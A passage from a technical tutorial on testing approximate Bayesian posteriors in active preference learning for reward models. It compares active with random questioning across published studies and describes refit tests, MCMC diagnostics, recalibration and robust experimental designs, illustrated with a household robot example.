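Under an exact posterior, the question with the highest EIG provides at least as much expected information as a random question does on average, because a maximum can't be lower than an average. The size of the advantage varies. Suppose again that one in five of the household robot's pairs is of type B. For the first question, the best choice has an EIG of 0.531 bits, and a random pair averages 0.496. After one "right" answer to A, the best choice has an EIG of 0.495 bits, and a random pair averages only 0.268.

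This advantage is an average over the annotators that are plausible under the posterior, and it applies to one question at a time. Random questions can do better with a single annotator who happens to give unlucky answers. But if an active system does worse than random questioning across many annotators, the problem is probably in the posterior, the response model or the selection score.

The comparison can miss a dropped hypothesis if both versions have dropped it. Suppose a second robot asks random questions but uses the same set of samples as the robot without Quiet. The second robot does ask question B, but the answers can't restore Quiet. Both robots end up with the same log score on random pairs, 0.98 bits.

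The result changes if the tester fits a sound posterior, one that includes Quiet, to each robot's answers. The active robot's answers are all about A, so its refitted posterior scores 0.62 bits. Two "right" answers to B lower the twin's score to 0.47. Refitting both records with the same sound model shows which questions were more useful. Most published studies instead keep each system's own approximation, so they compare whole systems.

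### Language reward models

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, compared active with random questioning using human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts. Their posterior was an ensemble of reward models that all started from the same pre-trained language model with 417 million parameters. Each member had a different random final layer and gave different weights to the training examples. To choose a question, the system drew 16 comparisons at random from a pool of 92,858 and picked one of them.

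One study tested three rules for choosing comparisons against random selection. The first rule chose the comparison whose answer was hardest for the model to predict, the second used Thompson sampling, and the third chose the comparison on which the ensemble members' predicted probabilities varied most. After 4,096 answers, with five training runs for each rule, none had performed significantly better than random selection.

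The experiment could have missed a modest gain. Even when trained on the whole pool, the model agreed with the human labellers on only 61.8% of test comparisons, with a 95% interval of ±3 points over five runs. Guessing achieves 50%, so there was little room for the rules to differ.

Gleave and Irving considered three explanations for the tie: poor uncertainty estimates, a poor rule for using them to choose questions, and a pool whose comparisons were all about equally informative. To test the first, they trained a separate model on all the human answers and used it as a synthetic annotator with known answer probabilities. This let them check whether the ensemble's members disagreed most where its predictions were most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42.

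The ensemble's average forecasts were nevertheless well calibrated, so this posterior would have passed a calibration check even though disagreement among the ensemble's members poorly predicted its errors. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they all came from the same pre-trained model. They mostly blame the uncertainty estimates, partly because the variance rule had worked in earlier research by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who found gains on about three quarters of their simulated robotics and Atari tasks.

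Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used the same data in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. They also blamed poor uncertainty estimates, but added that systems which choose questions in batches tend to pick near-duplicates. The household robot example shows why duplicates are wasteful. After one "right" answer to A, question B is worth 0.495 bits, but two copies of B in the same batch are worth only 0.70 bits together, rather than 0.99, because the second answer partly repeats the first.

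Melo and colleagues used a posterior made of an ensemble of small networks, which took as input the internal representations of a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. Choosing by EIG alone again tied with random selection on the Reddit test set, even with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical EIG batch were distinct. When they added a term that favours prompts unlike those already chosen, the system needed 33% fewer answers than random selection to do equally well. On a separate test set of news summaries, it needed 68% fewer.

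A different rule found better questions in the same pool, so the tie probably didn't occur because the pool's questions were all about equally informative. This result doesn't show that the reward posterior had improved, because the extra term measures how widely the prompts are spread and doesn't use anyone's preferences. However, both parts of the score seemed to help in the ablations.

### Five approximations on twelve control tasks

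Zhou and Biyik compared active and random versions of five approximate posteriors, including PreferenceEKF, their own Kalman filter for neural networks. They used 12 tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded movements by simulated robots. Each version started with eight answers and then asked 60 questions from a pool of 150,000. The annotators were synthetic and chose the worse movement roughly 5% to 15% of the time.

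The researchers ran each version 12 times and measured the log-likelihood of 3,000 test comparisons after each answer. This is the log score with its sign reversed, so higher is better. They summarised each run by the normalised area under the curve of log-likelihood against number of answers, which is larger when learning is fast as well as when the final result is good. In the table, the effect size is the difference between the active and random versions divided by the standard deviation between runs.

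| Approximation | Active minus random | One-sided p-value | Effect size | Active version's distance behind active PreferenceEKF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | 0.59 | 0 |
| MCMC on the network's last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 | 1.92 | 0.01 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 4.93 | 0.05 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | −0.36 | 0.25 |

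Active PreferenceEKF significantly outperformed the active ensemble, Laplace and dropout versions, but not active MCMC (p = 0.064) or its own random version. Zhou and Biyik write in an appendix that every active version outperformed its random counterpart under EIG, but their tests support this only for the ensemble, Laplace and MCMC. Active dropout did slightly worse than random dropout, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

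The gain from active questions is a poor way to rank these posteriors. The ensemble gained by far the most, yet PreferenceEKF with random questions still finished about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with active ones. A system that learns well from the answers to almost any 60 questions has less to gain from choosing the questions. Studies should therefore compare an active system with the best available random one, as well as with its own random version.

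The calibration results also favoured PreferenceEKF, though the main ones come from only three runs on one task. It had the lowest expected calibration error, and only the active ensemble had a lower Brier score. In plots that pool all the tasks, PreferenceEKF and MCMC had the smallest calibration errors. The ensemble therefore gained more from active questioning than PreferenceEKF and MCMC did, even though they were better calibrated.

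The results also depended on the score used to select questions. EIG was the only score with which all five active versions matched or beat their random counterparts. When the researchers chose questions by disagreement between sampled models, or by predictive entropy alone, PreferenceEKF and MCMC were still the best learners overall, but neither benefited from active questioning. With disagreement, active PreferenceEKF did very badly on two tasks, including one with a robot hand twirling a pen, even though it had at least matched its random counterpart under EIG.

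The results were worse with crowd-sourced human answers than with synthetic ones. None of the five methods predicted the test answers well, and no active version beat its random version. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the crowd held several different preferences, which a model of one annotator can't represent. That would be misspecification, but the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from others, such as careless answers.

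Zhou and Biyik used the learned rewards to train controllers, and all the methods led to similar performance, so comparing the robots' eventual behaviour would have hidden most of the differences between the methods. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) had already found, in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, that in many standard tasks where a controller learns from recorded data, replacing every reward with zero or another constant gave results as good as the true rewards, or better. The quality of the recorded movements mattered more than the reward. The tester can learn almost nothing about the reward posterior from a tie in final performance on such a task, and should score predictions of the annotator's answers instead.

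Shin and colleagues selected tasks where the reward matters and designed new ones, such as making a robot circle a maze when no recording contains a complete circuit. They found that ensemble disagreement outperformed the alternatives, including EIG. The later result for PreferenceEKF was the opposite, so the best selection score probably depends on the task and the approximation.

### Two apparently conflicting results from 2026

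*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no benefit from active selection over random selection in online direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts a language model towards preferred responses without training a separate reward model. In the online form, the current model writes the responses that the annotator compares. The experiments covered four language models of up to 7 billion parameters and used AI judges instead of human annotators.

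For one of these models, Qwen3-1.7B, active selection had no statistically significant advantage under any of the judges shown, and it did worse than random selection when GPT-5-mini was the judge. Each round of questions and training also took about 20 times as long as with random selection. The slowdown depends on the method, since active questions lengthened PreferenceEKF's runs only from 9.9 to 12.1 minutes.

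Active selection did help with one fragile model, Gemma-2B. Under one judge, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points (with a standard deviation of 15.9, because only some runs collapsed), while active selection left accuracy almost unchanged. But active selection did not meaningfully increase how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses. That measure was unreliable, since some models that a weak judge preferred more than 90% of the time had lost over ten points of benchmark accuracy.

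The system in this study had a single reward estimate, so the study doesn't test a reward posterior. The system chose the prompts for which the language model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which DPO derives from the language model's probabilities. Under Bradley–Terry, a large difference in reward means that one answer already has a high predicted probability. The EIG of every pair is also zero when there is only one reward estimate. The result is a good reason to include a random baseline, but it isn't evidence that a reward posterior is bad.

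Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) found much larger savings in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter language model using simulated answers from a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. With fewer than 20,000 answers, their best method matched conventional offline training on 200,000. They project a thousandfold saving at a million answers, but they extrapolated that figure from fitted curves.

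The tenfold saving combines several changes. The study compares four methods:

| Method | When the language model updates | Pair shown to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all the answers are in | Two responses from the original model |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 answers | Two responses from the latest model |
| Online | After every 64 answers | A random two of 16 responses from the current model |
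| Information-directed | After every 64 answers | The two of 16 whose predicted result varies most across 100 ensemble members |

The headline figure compares the offline and information-directed methods, which differ in how they choose questions, but also in how often the language model learns and which model writes the responses. The online method also needed a small positive constant in its training signal to keep performance from collapsing partway through. Apart from the choice of questions, these changes would help even if the system had no measure of uncertainty.

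Comparing the online and information-directed methods comes much closer to isolating the effect of choosing questions by uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided selection each bring enormous gains, but they plot this comparison without quantifying the difference. The tenfold saving therefore can't be used to estimate how much the ensemble's uncertainty contributes. The chosen pairs also train the language model directly, so a more varied pair could help for reasons largely unrelated to the reward posterior.

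Their selection rule is essentially the variance rule that failed for Gleave and Irving, but the conditions were more favourable. Each of the 100 ensemble members includes a random network that training never changes, which helps the members stay different where the answers don't constrain them. The system also chose among 120 pairs of new responses to each prompt. Some of those pairs were useless, and a random choice will sometimes waste a question on one. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

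The simulated annotator was also favourable, because it always answered according to the Bradley–Terry model that the learner assumed and never tired. PreferenceEKF's results with crowd-sourced answers are a reason to expect smaller gains with people, although Melo and colleagues did find savings with human answers.

### What a tie can mean

A tie between active and random questioning is hard to interpret because even a good posterior can produce one. If every question in the pool is about equally useful, no posterior can choose much better than chance. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* gives an example in which the learner has to identify the better option in each of $d$ unrelated questions. The reward difference is 1 for all but one question, where it is a small number $\epsilon$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, asking each question equally often takes about $d/\epsilon^2$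 answers, while concentrating on the hard question takes about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 15 questions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 1,500 answers against 115. If all 15 differences were 1, both methods would need about 15.

Before running a random version, a tester can estimate how much active questioning could improve on it by comparing the highest expected information gain (EIG) in the question pool with the average. If the two are close, active and random questioning should perform about equally well. But the estimate comes from the posterior under test, so the tester should repeat the calculation with a second posterior built from fresh samples.

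Even with a good posterior, a poor selection score can make active questioning do worse than random questioning. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* includes a simulation with 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, where all the hard questions depend on the same unknown quantity. A rule that always chose the question with the smallest estimated reward difference asked mostly hard questions and learned little about the rest. After both 10,048 and 20,000 answers, it had settled fewer questions than any other method, including random selection. The answers followed the assumed response model, so misspecification doesn't explain the result.

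The result can also depend on when the comparison ends. The same study found that, on a dataset of human judgements about chatbot replies, learning under one standard design rule was fast at first and then stalled, while learning under the smallest-difference rule started slowly and caught up. A tester should choose the number of questions in advance or compare entire learning curves.

Of the possible explanations, weak uncertainty estimates matter most for diagnosing a posterior. Gleave and Irving's test with a synthetic annotator is good evidence for this explanation because it examines the ensemble's disagreement directly, without relying on any selection rule. A tie between active and random questioning would not have been enough on its own to show that the ensemble was at fault.

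Beating random questioning shows that the posterior can be used to find some useful questions, but not that its probabilities are right or that it has kept every plausible reward function. Consistently losing to random questioning is more worrying, especially with synthetic annotators who follow the assumed response model. In that case, unless the loss is due to chance, the problem must be in the system's computation or its selection score.

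### A random arm inside one collection

A tester can make this comparison during ordinary data collection by including a small random arm. In a session with one annotator, the system mixes random questions among the active ones and keeps two posteriors, one updated only on the active answers and the other only on the random answers. Before each random answer arrives, the system predicts it from both posteriors, each based on the same number of answers. It then updates the random posterior on the answer. The tester doesn't need a separate test set, because the system predicts each random answer before training on it.

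Suppose the active robot without Quiet asks only questions of type A, while its random arm contains 15 questions, including three of type B, all of which the annotator answers "right". The tester fits a sound posterior that includes Quiet to each arm. The two posteriors predict the first B answer equally badly, because neither has yet been fitted to a B answer. The random arm's posterior gives "right" a probability of 0.79 on the second B question and 0.89 on the third, while the active arm's gives 0.42 on both. Together, the three answers favour the random arm by a factor of only about four.

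The same three answers are much stronger evidence when used as a held-out test, because the faulty robot's posterior gave them a probability of 0.001. Within one session, a system should therefore use random answers to test the main posterior rather than to train a rival posterior. In either case, it can add the answers to the main posterior afterwards.

An arm that asks only random questions is more useful when many annotators take part. The system assigns each new session to an arm at random, for example placing one annotator in ten in the random arm. Both arms should draw questions from the same pool, use the same prior and updates, and ask a fixed number of questions, because a stopping rule could end the active sessions earlier. Every session includes held-out random comparisons, and the tester compares the two arms' average log scores on them.

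If scores vary between sessions with standard deviation $s$, the smallest difference that a one-sided 5% test will detect 80% of the time is roughly

$$\delta \approx 2.5\, s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_R}}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of active and random sessions. With 15 held-out answers from an annotator who is 90% reliable, chance alone gives a session's score a standard deviation of about 0.25 bits, even if the forecasts are perfect. With 180 active sessions and 20 random ones, the test can detect a difference of about 0.15 bits. That is roughly what the robot's missing hypothesis costs after refitting, if every annotator wants quiet. An equal split of the 200 sessions would lower the limit to 0.09 bits. Adding more active sessions without more random ones barely helps, because most of the remaining noise comes from the small arm.

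Real annotators differ from one another, which makes $s$ larger. The comparison is much easier with synthetic annotators, since the tester knows their answer probabilities and can calculate each session's expected score without the noise from individual answers. It makes sense to start with them and then use the human arm to check whether the gain holds with people.

Among the five approximations, PreferenceEKF had an effect size of 0.59, which would take about 36 runs in each arm to detect. With the 12 that Zhou and Biyik made, a real effect of that size would reach significance only about four times in ten, so their result doesn't rule out a small gain. Their p-values suggest that each run was an average over all 12 tasks. Sessions on a single task would be noisier. If the noise were independent across tasks, detecting the same effect would take about 430 sessions in each arm, while detecting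 the ensemble's much larger gain would take about six.

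## Finding the cause of a failed check

A failed check doesn't show whether the approximation, the model or the annotator is at fault, and each needs a different remedy. The best way to tell them apart is to recompute the posterior from the same answers with a slower, more accurate method.

### The refit test

The refit should change the computation and nothing else:

1. Keep the questions, answers, prior and response model as they are, and leave out the held-out answers.
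2. Start again from the prior, because the current posterior may already lack a hypothesis. The usual method is MCMC with long chains from many widely spread starting points.
3. Run the accurate method twice with different random seeds, to see how much its results vary by chance.
4. Compare the old and new forecasts on a fixed set of comparisons, and the old and new EIG of the candidate questions.
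5. Repeat the failed check with the new posterior.

If the forecasts or the question ranking change by clearly more than they do between the two accurate runs, the approximation was at fault. If they don't and the check still fails, the tester should suspect the response model, the reward features or the annotator. If they do and the check still fails, the approximation and one of these are probably both at fault.

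Suppose the household robot without Quiet has heard "right" three times on question A, and the annotator has answered "right" to two held-out pairs of type B. The result of the refit depends on whether the designer's model included Quiet.

| | Forecast of "left" on B | EIG of A | EIG of B | Probability of the two held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current posterior | 0.90 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.01 |
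| Refit, Quiet in the model | 0.58 | 0.003 | 0.512 | 0.33 |
| Refit, Quiet not in the model | 0.90 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.01 |

In the second row, the refit changes the forecast and reverses the ranking, and the held-out answers are no longer unusual, so the sampler caused the failed check. In the third row, the refit changes none of these, so the designer has to add a reward function.

Rank order alone can be misleading because questions with nearly equal EIGs can swap ranks for no important reason. A better measure is the refitted EIG of the question ranked first under the old posterior, divided by the best refitted EIG. For the robot, this ratio is 0.003/0.512, or less than 1%, so its next question would be expected to provide almost no information.

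The refit has to use the answers from this session, since a method's performance elsewhere is a poor guide to how well it handles them. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, argues that the quality of an approximation depends on how it interacts with the model, the optimiser and the data, so one that looks severe in one setting can be mild in another. Farquhar also recommends judging approximations by how useful they are for decisions, which is a good reason to compare forecasts and question values instead of network parameters.

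*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) shows how much the inference method can matter. The task was to locate two hidden signal sources, which produces a posterior with several peaks. With a correct model, variational inference failed to reduce the prediction error over the session, while MCMC brought it close to zero. Each method also chose its own measurements, so the gap reflects poorly chosen measurements as well as poor inference. Each MCMC run discarded 10,000 steps and kept 100,000, and a session of 30 measurements took about 12 hours. That is fast enough to refit after an alarm but too slow to refit after every answer.

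Running a long MCMC chain over all the parameters of a large neural network is infeasible. A tester can freeze every layer except the last and run MCMC on that layer, but this only tests the approximation there. It can't show whether the frozen layers represent what the annotator cares about.

### Cheaper warning signs

Some diagnostics need no refit. For a weighted set of $M$ samples, the effective sample size is

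$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_m w_m\right)^2}{\sum_m w_m^2}$$

The effective sample size equals $M$ when the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single sample holds nearly all the weight. The similar measure for MCMC is $N/(1 + 2\sum_t \rho_t)$, where $N$ is the number of draws and $\rho_t$ is the correlation between draws $t$ steps apart. If that correlation is $0.9^t$, 10,000 draws are equivalent to about 530 independent ones.

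A tester can check a Gaussian approximation $q(r)$ by drawing reward functions from it and giving each the importance weight

$$w_m = \frac{p(r_m)\prod_i P(y_i \mid Q_i, r_m)}{q(r_m)}$$

If $q$ matches the exact posterior, all the weights are equal. If $q$ is too narrow, a few draws from its tails get very large weights. The tester fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights, and its shape parameter $k$ measures how heavy the tail of the weight distribution is. For positive $k$, this tail falls off roughly as $w^{-1/k}$. The weights have infinite variance when $k$ is above 0.5, and a common rule is to distrust the approximation when $k$ is above 0.7.

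This rule misses moderate overconfidence. If both distributions are normal with the same mean and $q$ is $c < 1$ times the correct width, the shape is $k = 1 - c^2$. A posterior half the correct width gives 0.75 and fails, but one that is 20% too narrow gives 0.36 and passes. A posterior twice the correct width has no heavy tail, and its effective sample size is still 66% of the maximum.

For MCMC, the standard sign of trouble is disagreement between chains. If each chain has $n$ draws, $W$ is the average variance within a chain and $V$ is the variance of the chain means, then

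$$\hat{R} = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n} + \frac{V}{W}}$$

Values of $\hat{R}$ very close to 1 are good, and many analysts require less than 1.01. Suppose a continuous version of the robot's model has one peak where the reward difference on question B is 2.2 and another where it is −2.2, and $W$ is 1. If three chains explore the first peak and one explores the second, $\hat{R}$ is 2.4. If all four explore the first, $\hat{R}$ is 1.0 even though they have missed the second. When each random start has a 20% chance of reaching the second peak, four starts all miss it 41% of the time, but 20 starts all miss it about 1% of the time. Even when the chains find both peaks, the share of chains in each depends on the starting points rather than the posterior, so the tester still has to estimate each peak's probability separately.

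$\hat{R}$ can also miss bias within a single peak. Säilynoja and colleagues point to a case where very long chains passed this check despite bias in a funnel-shaped posterior. Funnels are common in hierarchical models, such as those in which many annotators' preferences vary around a shared average. Divergence warnings from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo revealed the problem in that case, but they have missed other failures and sometimes give false alarms. None of these signs shows the direction or size of the bias.

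They also depend on samples the method has already drawn, so they can all fail to detect that others are missing. If the robot holds 500 samples of Speed and 300 of Smoothness, its effective sample size after three "right" answers is about 300. A complete set of 800 would have about 400, and the difference is too small to raise an alarm.

### Using repeats to measure noise

When a refit leaves the forecasts unchanged, the next step is to find out whether the annotator's answers are noisy or consistently different from what the model predicts. The tester can estimate the annotator's reliability $p$ from repeated questions by inverting the earlier formula for the disagreement rate, $d = 2p(1-p)$:

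$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

A disagreement rate of 42%, for example, implies 70% reliability. When the pairs differ in difficulty, a better method is to compare the observed rate with the model's average predicted rate for those pairs.

These estimates need many repeats. Suppose a tester repeats 20 pairs and sets an alarm to go off at seven or more disagreements. The alarm will go off falsely about 5% of the time if the annotator is 90% reliable, and will detect an annotator who is only 70% reliable 80% of the time. Few annotators would tolerate 20 repeats in a short session, so the tester will usually have to pool repeats across people.

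A single repeat can still help to explain a surprising answer. Suppose the robot gave "left" a probability of 0.9, the annotator answered "right", and the robot asks again. A second "right" is nine times as likely if the annotator prefers the right-hand option as if the first answer was a slip. But such repeats can't go into the estimate of $d$, because the robot asks them only after a surprising answer.

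In a Bradley–Terry model, the answers determine only the product of $\beta$ and the reward difference. If the reward scale is free to vary, smaller reward differences can account for extra noise. A wrong noise level does the most damage when the designer has fixed both $\beta$ and the reward scale.

If repeated answers agree but the forecasts keep failing on one kind of pair, a missing feature is the likely cause. Failures that cluster late in the session suggest tiredness or changing preferences.

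### Which faults each check can detect

The table assumes that synthetic annotators use the learner's own response model and that the refit keeps it too.

| Fault | Prior SBC | Posterior SBC | Posterior predictive check | Predicted against realised gain, with e-values | Held-out random comparisons | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped hypothesis | Yes, if the simulated systems drop it too: the known reward falls outside the draws | Only if each new posterior starts from fresh samples | Rarely: the selected questions avoid it | Rarely: both numbers leave it out | Yes, if some pairs separate it from the rest | Yes, if a start reaches it |
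| Overconfidence | Yes: ranks pile up at both ends | Usually, but more weakly, since the simulated rewards are too alike | Weakly: the same answers shaped the posterior | Yes, once confident forecasts fail | Large errors only | Yes: forecasts become less extreme |
| Underconfidence | Yes: ranks pile up in the middle | Usually, but more weakly | Weakly, for the same reason | Slowly: answers surprise less than predicted | Large errors only | Yes: forecasts become more extreme |
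| Wrong noise level | No: synthetic annotators have the assumed level | No, for the same reason | Yes: contradictions and repeats | Yes, once forecasts are confident | Large errors only | No: the refit assumes the same level |
| Drifting preferences | No: synthetic annotators don't drift | No, for the same reason | Yes, if the statistic compares early and late answers | Yes, if some bets start late | Yes, if the pairs are spread out | No: the refit assumes fixed preferences |

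SBC and refitting detect only the first three faults, which are computational errors. If a system passes SBC and its forecasts barely change after a refit, but they don't appear to match the held-out answers, the problem is most likely in the model or the annotator.

Two faults can also partly cancel out. If the posterior approximation is too narrow and the response model assumes too much noise, the errors can roughly offset each other, and the forecasts then look calibrated. Fixing only one fault would make a previously passing check fail, so the tester should rerun the checks after every repair.

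### Repairing the approximation

The simplest repair is to continue from the refitted posterior. The old answers remain sound evidence, even though a bad posterior chose the questions.

A sample-based system can instead draw new reward functions from the prior and weight them by all the answers so far. This restores Quiet to 0.4 in the robot's case. Small random edits to the surviving samples are not enough, since they explore only nearby reward functions. It takes about 300 draws to have a 95% chance of including a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.01. After dozens of answers, hardly any prior draws will fit the data, so the new samples will usually need MCMC steps as well.

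If a better method is too slow to use routinely, the tester can correct the width of the fast one. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, extend prior SBC to do this. They draw known values $\theta^l$ from the prior, simulate data, fit the approximate posterior and compute

$$z^l = \frac{\theta^l - \mu^l}{\sigma^l}$$

where $\mu^l$ and $\sigma^l$ are the mean and standard deviation of that posterior. With an exact posterior, the $z$-scores have a standard deviation of 1. If it is larger, they widen the real posterior around its mean by that factor.

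In a test on a normal model whose posterior was deliberately made three times too narrow, the method estimated a widening factor of 3.08. The adjusted 95% intervals contained the true value 95.1% of the time. For variational inference on a standard example, which estimates an average effect across eight schools, the factor was about 2.5. Doubling the width would roughly have matched an accurate MCMC posterior, but the variational posteriors were also off-centre by varying amounts, so the intervals needed extra width to cover the true value often enough.

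For elicitation, the natural quantity to adjust is the reward difference between two options. The method corrects one such difference at a time and isn't meant to repair the whole distribution. It also can't create a missing peak. All the samples of the robot without Quiet have a reward difference of 2.2 on question B, so their spread is zero, and multiplying it by any factor can't widen it.

Cai and colleagues show that drawing the known values from the current posterior, so that the correction suits this annotator, can distort a posterior that was already exact. In their example, the exact posterior has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, and the "correction" changes these to 0.75 and 0.61. The known values come from around 0.5, but each new fit starts again from a prior centred on zero, so its estimates are too low. The method then corrects for this ordinary pull towards the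 prior as if it were an error. Posterior SBC avoids the problem by keeping the real data in the second fit.

Asking some questions at random helps protect against a posterior that has given a hypothesis too little probability without ruling it out, and it sacrifices little information. After one "right" answer to A, the exact robot loses about 9% of the expected information if it asks a random question one time in five. *Optimal experimental design* also suggests reintroducing randomness, but to protect against a wrong model.

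### Designs that allow for a wrong model

If the tester knows what the model lacks, the best remedy is to add it. *Optimal experimental design* describes adding nuisance parameters, which the system estimates and then averages over. For a careless annotator, this could be a guessing rate $\lambda$:

$$P_\lambda(a \succ b \mid r) = (1-\lambda)\,P(a \succ b \mid r) + \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

The designer also has to decide whether to keep the same $\lambda$ from one day to the next. It should stay the same if it reflects a person's general carelessness, but be redrawn if it reflects how tired they were that day. If preferences change over time, the system could let the reward function change between questions or give older answers less weight.

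Often nobody knows what is missing. Generalised Bayesian inference then replaces the response probability with a loss function $\ell$, which measures how badly a reward function fits an answer:

$$p_\omega(r \mid D) \propto p(r)\,\exp\!\Big(-\omega \sum_i \ell_r(Q_i, y_i)\Big)$$

If the loss is $-\log P(y_i \mid Q_i, r)$, this raises each response probability to the power $\omega$, and $\omega = 1$ gives the ordinary posterior. Smaller values make the system learn less from each answer. The household robot in the earlier case assumes the annotator is 90% reliable, but the annotator is 70% reliable. One answer should favour a reward function by a factor of 7/3, but the robot uses a factor of 9. Setting $\omega = 0.39$ corrects this.

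Barlas and colleagues use this posterior to learn from answers and to choose questions, which they rank by a matching score called the Gibbs expected information gain. In one test, simulated people rated their preference between two baskets of goods on a sliding scale. Each method asked ten questions, with $\omega = 0.6$ for the tempered versions. The table gives the average prediction error over 50 runs.

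| Inference and question choice | Correct model | 40% chance of a corrupted answer | Wrong noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior, EIG | 0.144 | 0.205 | 0.346 |
| Tempered posterior, Gibbs score | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.322 |
| Tempered posterior, random questions | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.354 |
| Tempered posterior, EIG | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.354 |

The standard errors range from about 0.01 to 0.03, so the Gibbs score and random questions are effectively tied. When answers were corrupted, tempering clearly helped if questions were chosen by the Gibbs score or at random, but it helped much less with the ordinary EIG. For preference elicitation, this evidence supports tempering the posterior more strongly than it supports the new selection score.

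Tempering can make predictions much worse when the model was already correct. In Barlas and colleagues' drug-concentration task, the best robust version with $\omega = 0.2$ had a prediction error of 0.37 when half the measurements were at risk of corruption, against 0.52 for the ordinary method. With clean data, however, a similar version had an error of 0.35, against 0.11 for the ordinary method. They have no automatic way to choose $\omega$ before the data arrive.

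Maximin design leads to a similar update. Abdulsamad and colleagues imagine an opponent who may distort the joint distribution of rewards and answers, up to a fixed KL divergence from the model. The system chooses the questions that give the most information in the worst case. The resulting update raises the response probability to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, where $\alpha$ is smaller if the opponent may distort the distribution more. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the selection score is roughly the EIG minus a penalty for questions whose realised gain varies widely.

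The benefit depended on the problem. In a simulated test of two product versions, where success rates varied more than the model assumed, the error fell from 0.106 with the ordinary method to 0.071 with $\alpha = 0.115$. In a regression with occasional extreme measurements, it fell only from 0.257 to 0.247. In another product test, with $\alpha = 0.147$, the maximin rule assigned all 100 subjects to one version and left the other untested, although its average error was slightly lower than with the Gibbs score (0.071 against 0.076). A robust rule can evidently concentrate its questions just as much as an ordinary one, so random comparisons are still needed.

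Tang and colleagues change the choice of questions but keep the ordinary posterior. If $f^*$ is the true function, $\bar f$ the best one in the model and $\hat f$ the learned one, the average squared error over the target cases is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\big]$$

No choice of questions can reduce the first term. The last term is negative when the learning error offsets the model's own error, an effect called de-amplification. The R-IDeA rule multiplies the expected information gain by two factors, one that is larger for questions resembling the target cases and another that is larger for de-amplifying questions. It estimates the second factor by training another predictor to fit the same data while disagreeing with the first predictor.

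With a straight line fitted to ten measurements from a curve, EIG did worse than random selection and R-IDeA did best. With the correct model, all the methods ended with similar errors. But when the true curve bent more sharply and R-IDeA gave little weight to resemblance to the target cases, it also did worse than random selection. R-IDeA seems poorly suited to corrupted data too. In Barlas and colleagues' regression with a 30% chance of corruption, its error was 0.72, compared with 0.55 for ordinary EIG and 0.48 for their best method.

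None of these designs can fix the robot that lacks the Quiet hypothesis. The EIG, Gibbs and maximin scores for question B are all zero, and so is the R-IDeA score, because it multiplies the EIG. A tester should therefore rule out a dropped hypothesis before switching to a robust design.

### A schedule for a robot user answering 60 questions

Suppose a household robot has a small reward model and one user who will answer 60 questions. A reasonable split is 45 active questions, 12 held-out random comparisons and 3 repeats. The tester divides the held-out pairs into four groups of three by which qualities conflict, and spreads the pairs over the session.

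Before the session, the tester runs prior SBC with 200 synthetic annotators, ranking the joint log-likelihood and a few reward differences. With 45 updates per run at one second each, the 200 runs take two and a half hours. The tester also simulates some careless annotators and sets the alarm rules before seeing any real answers.

After every answer, the system saves the forecast it made beforehand, re-estimates the chosen question's EIG from fresh samples, and updates the gain totals, the effective sample size and the e-value. The e-value's stake is best split among bets that start at answers 1, 16, 31 and 46.

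After every block of 15 answers, the system scores the held-out pairs and runs a posterior predictive check for drift. With only a few reward weights, refitting from 20 starting points may also be quick enough to do after every block, and would catch a dropped hypothesis before any check fails.

The alarm rules could be an e-value of 20, a drift p-value of 0.005 at any of the first three blocks, or two upsets in a held-out group of three. If the model is right and the held-out forecasts are near 0.9, these rules cause false alarms in at most about 5%, 3% and 11% of sessions. An unnecessary refit in up to one session in five is acceptable because it requires nothing from the user.

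When a check raises an alarm, the robot asks random questions while the refit runs. If the refit changes the forecasts, the robot continues from the new posterior. If not, it repeats the most surprising question once and suggests a break. If the user gives the same answer again, the designer probably needs to add a feature. A different answer suggests noise, and the robot can temper its updates or estimate a guessing rate. Three repeats from each user are too few to measure that user's reliability, but 20 users would supply 60.

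### A schedule for thousands of labels on language model outputs

Suppose a team uses an ensemble on top of a frozen language model and collects 5,000 comparisons of chatbot replies from many annotators, in batches of 100. It could split them into 4,000 active comparisons, 500 held-out random ones, 300 random ones that also train the ensemble, and 200 repeats. Half of the repeats would go to the same annotator and half to a different one.

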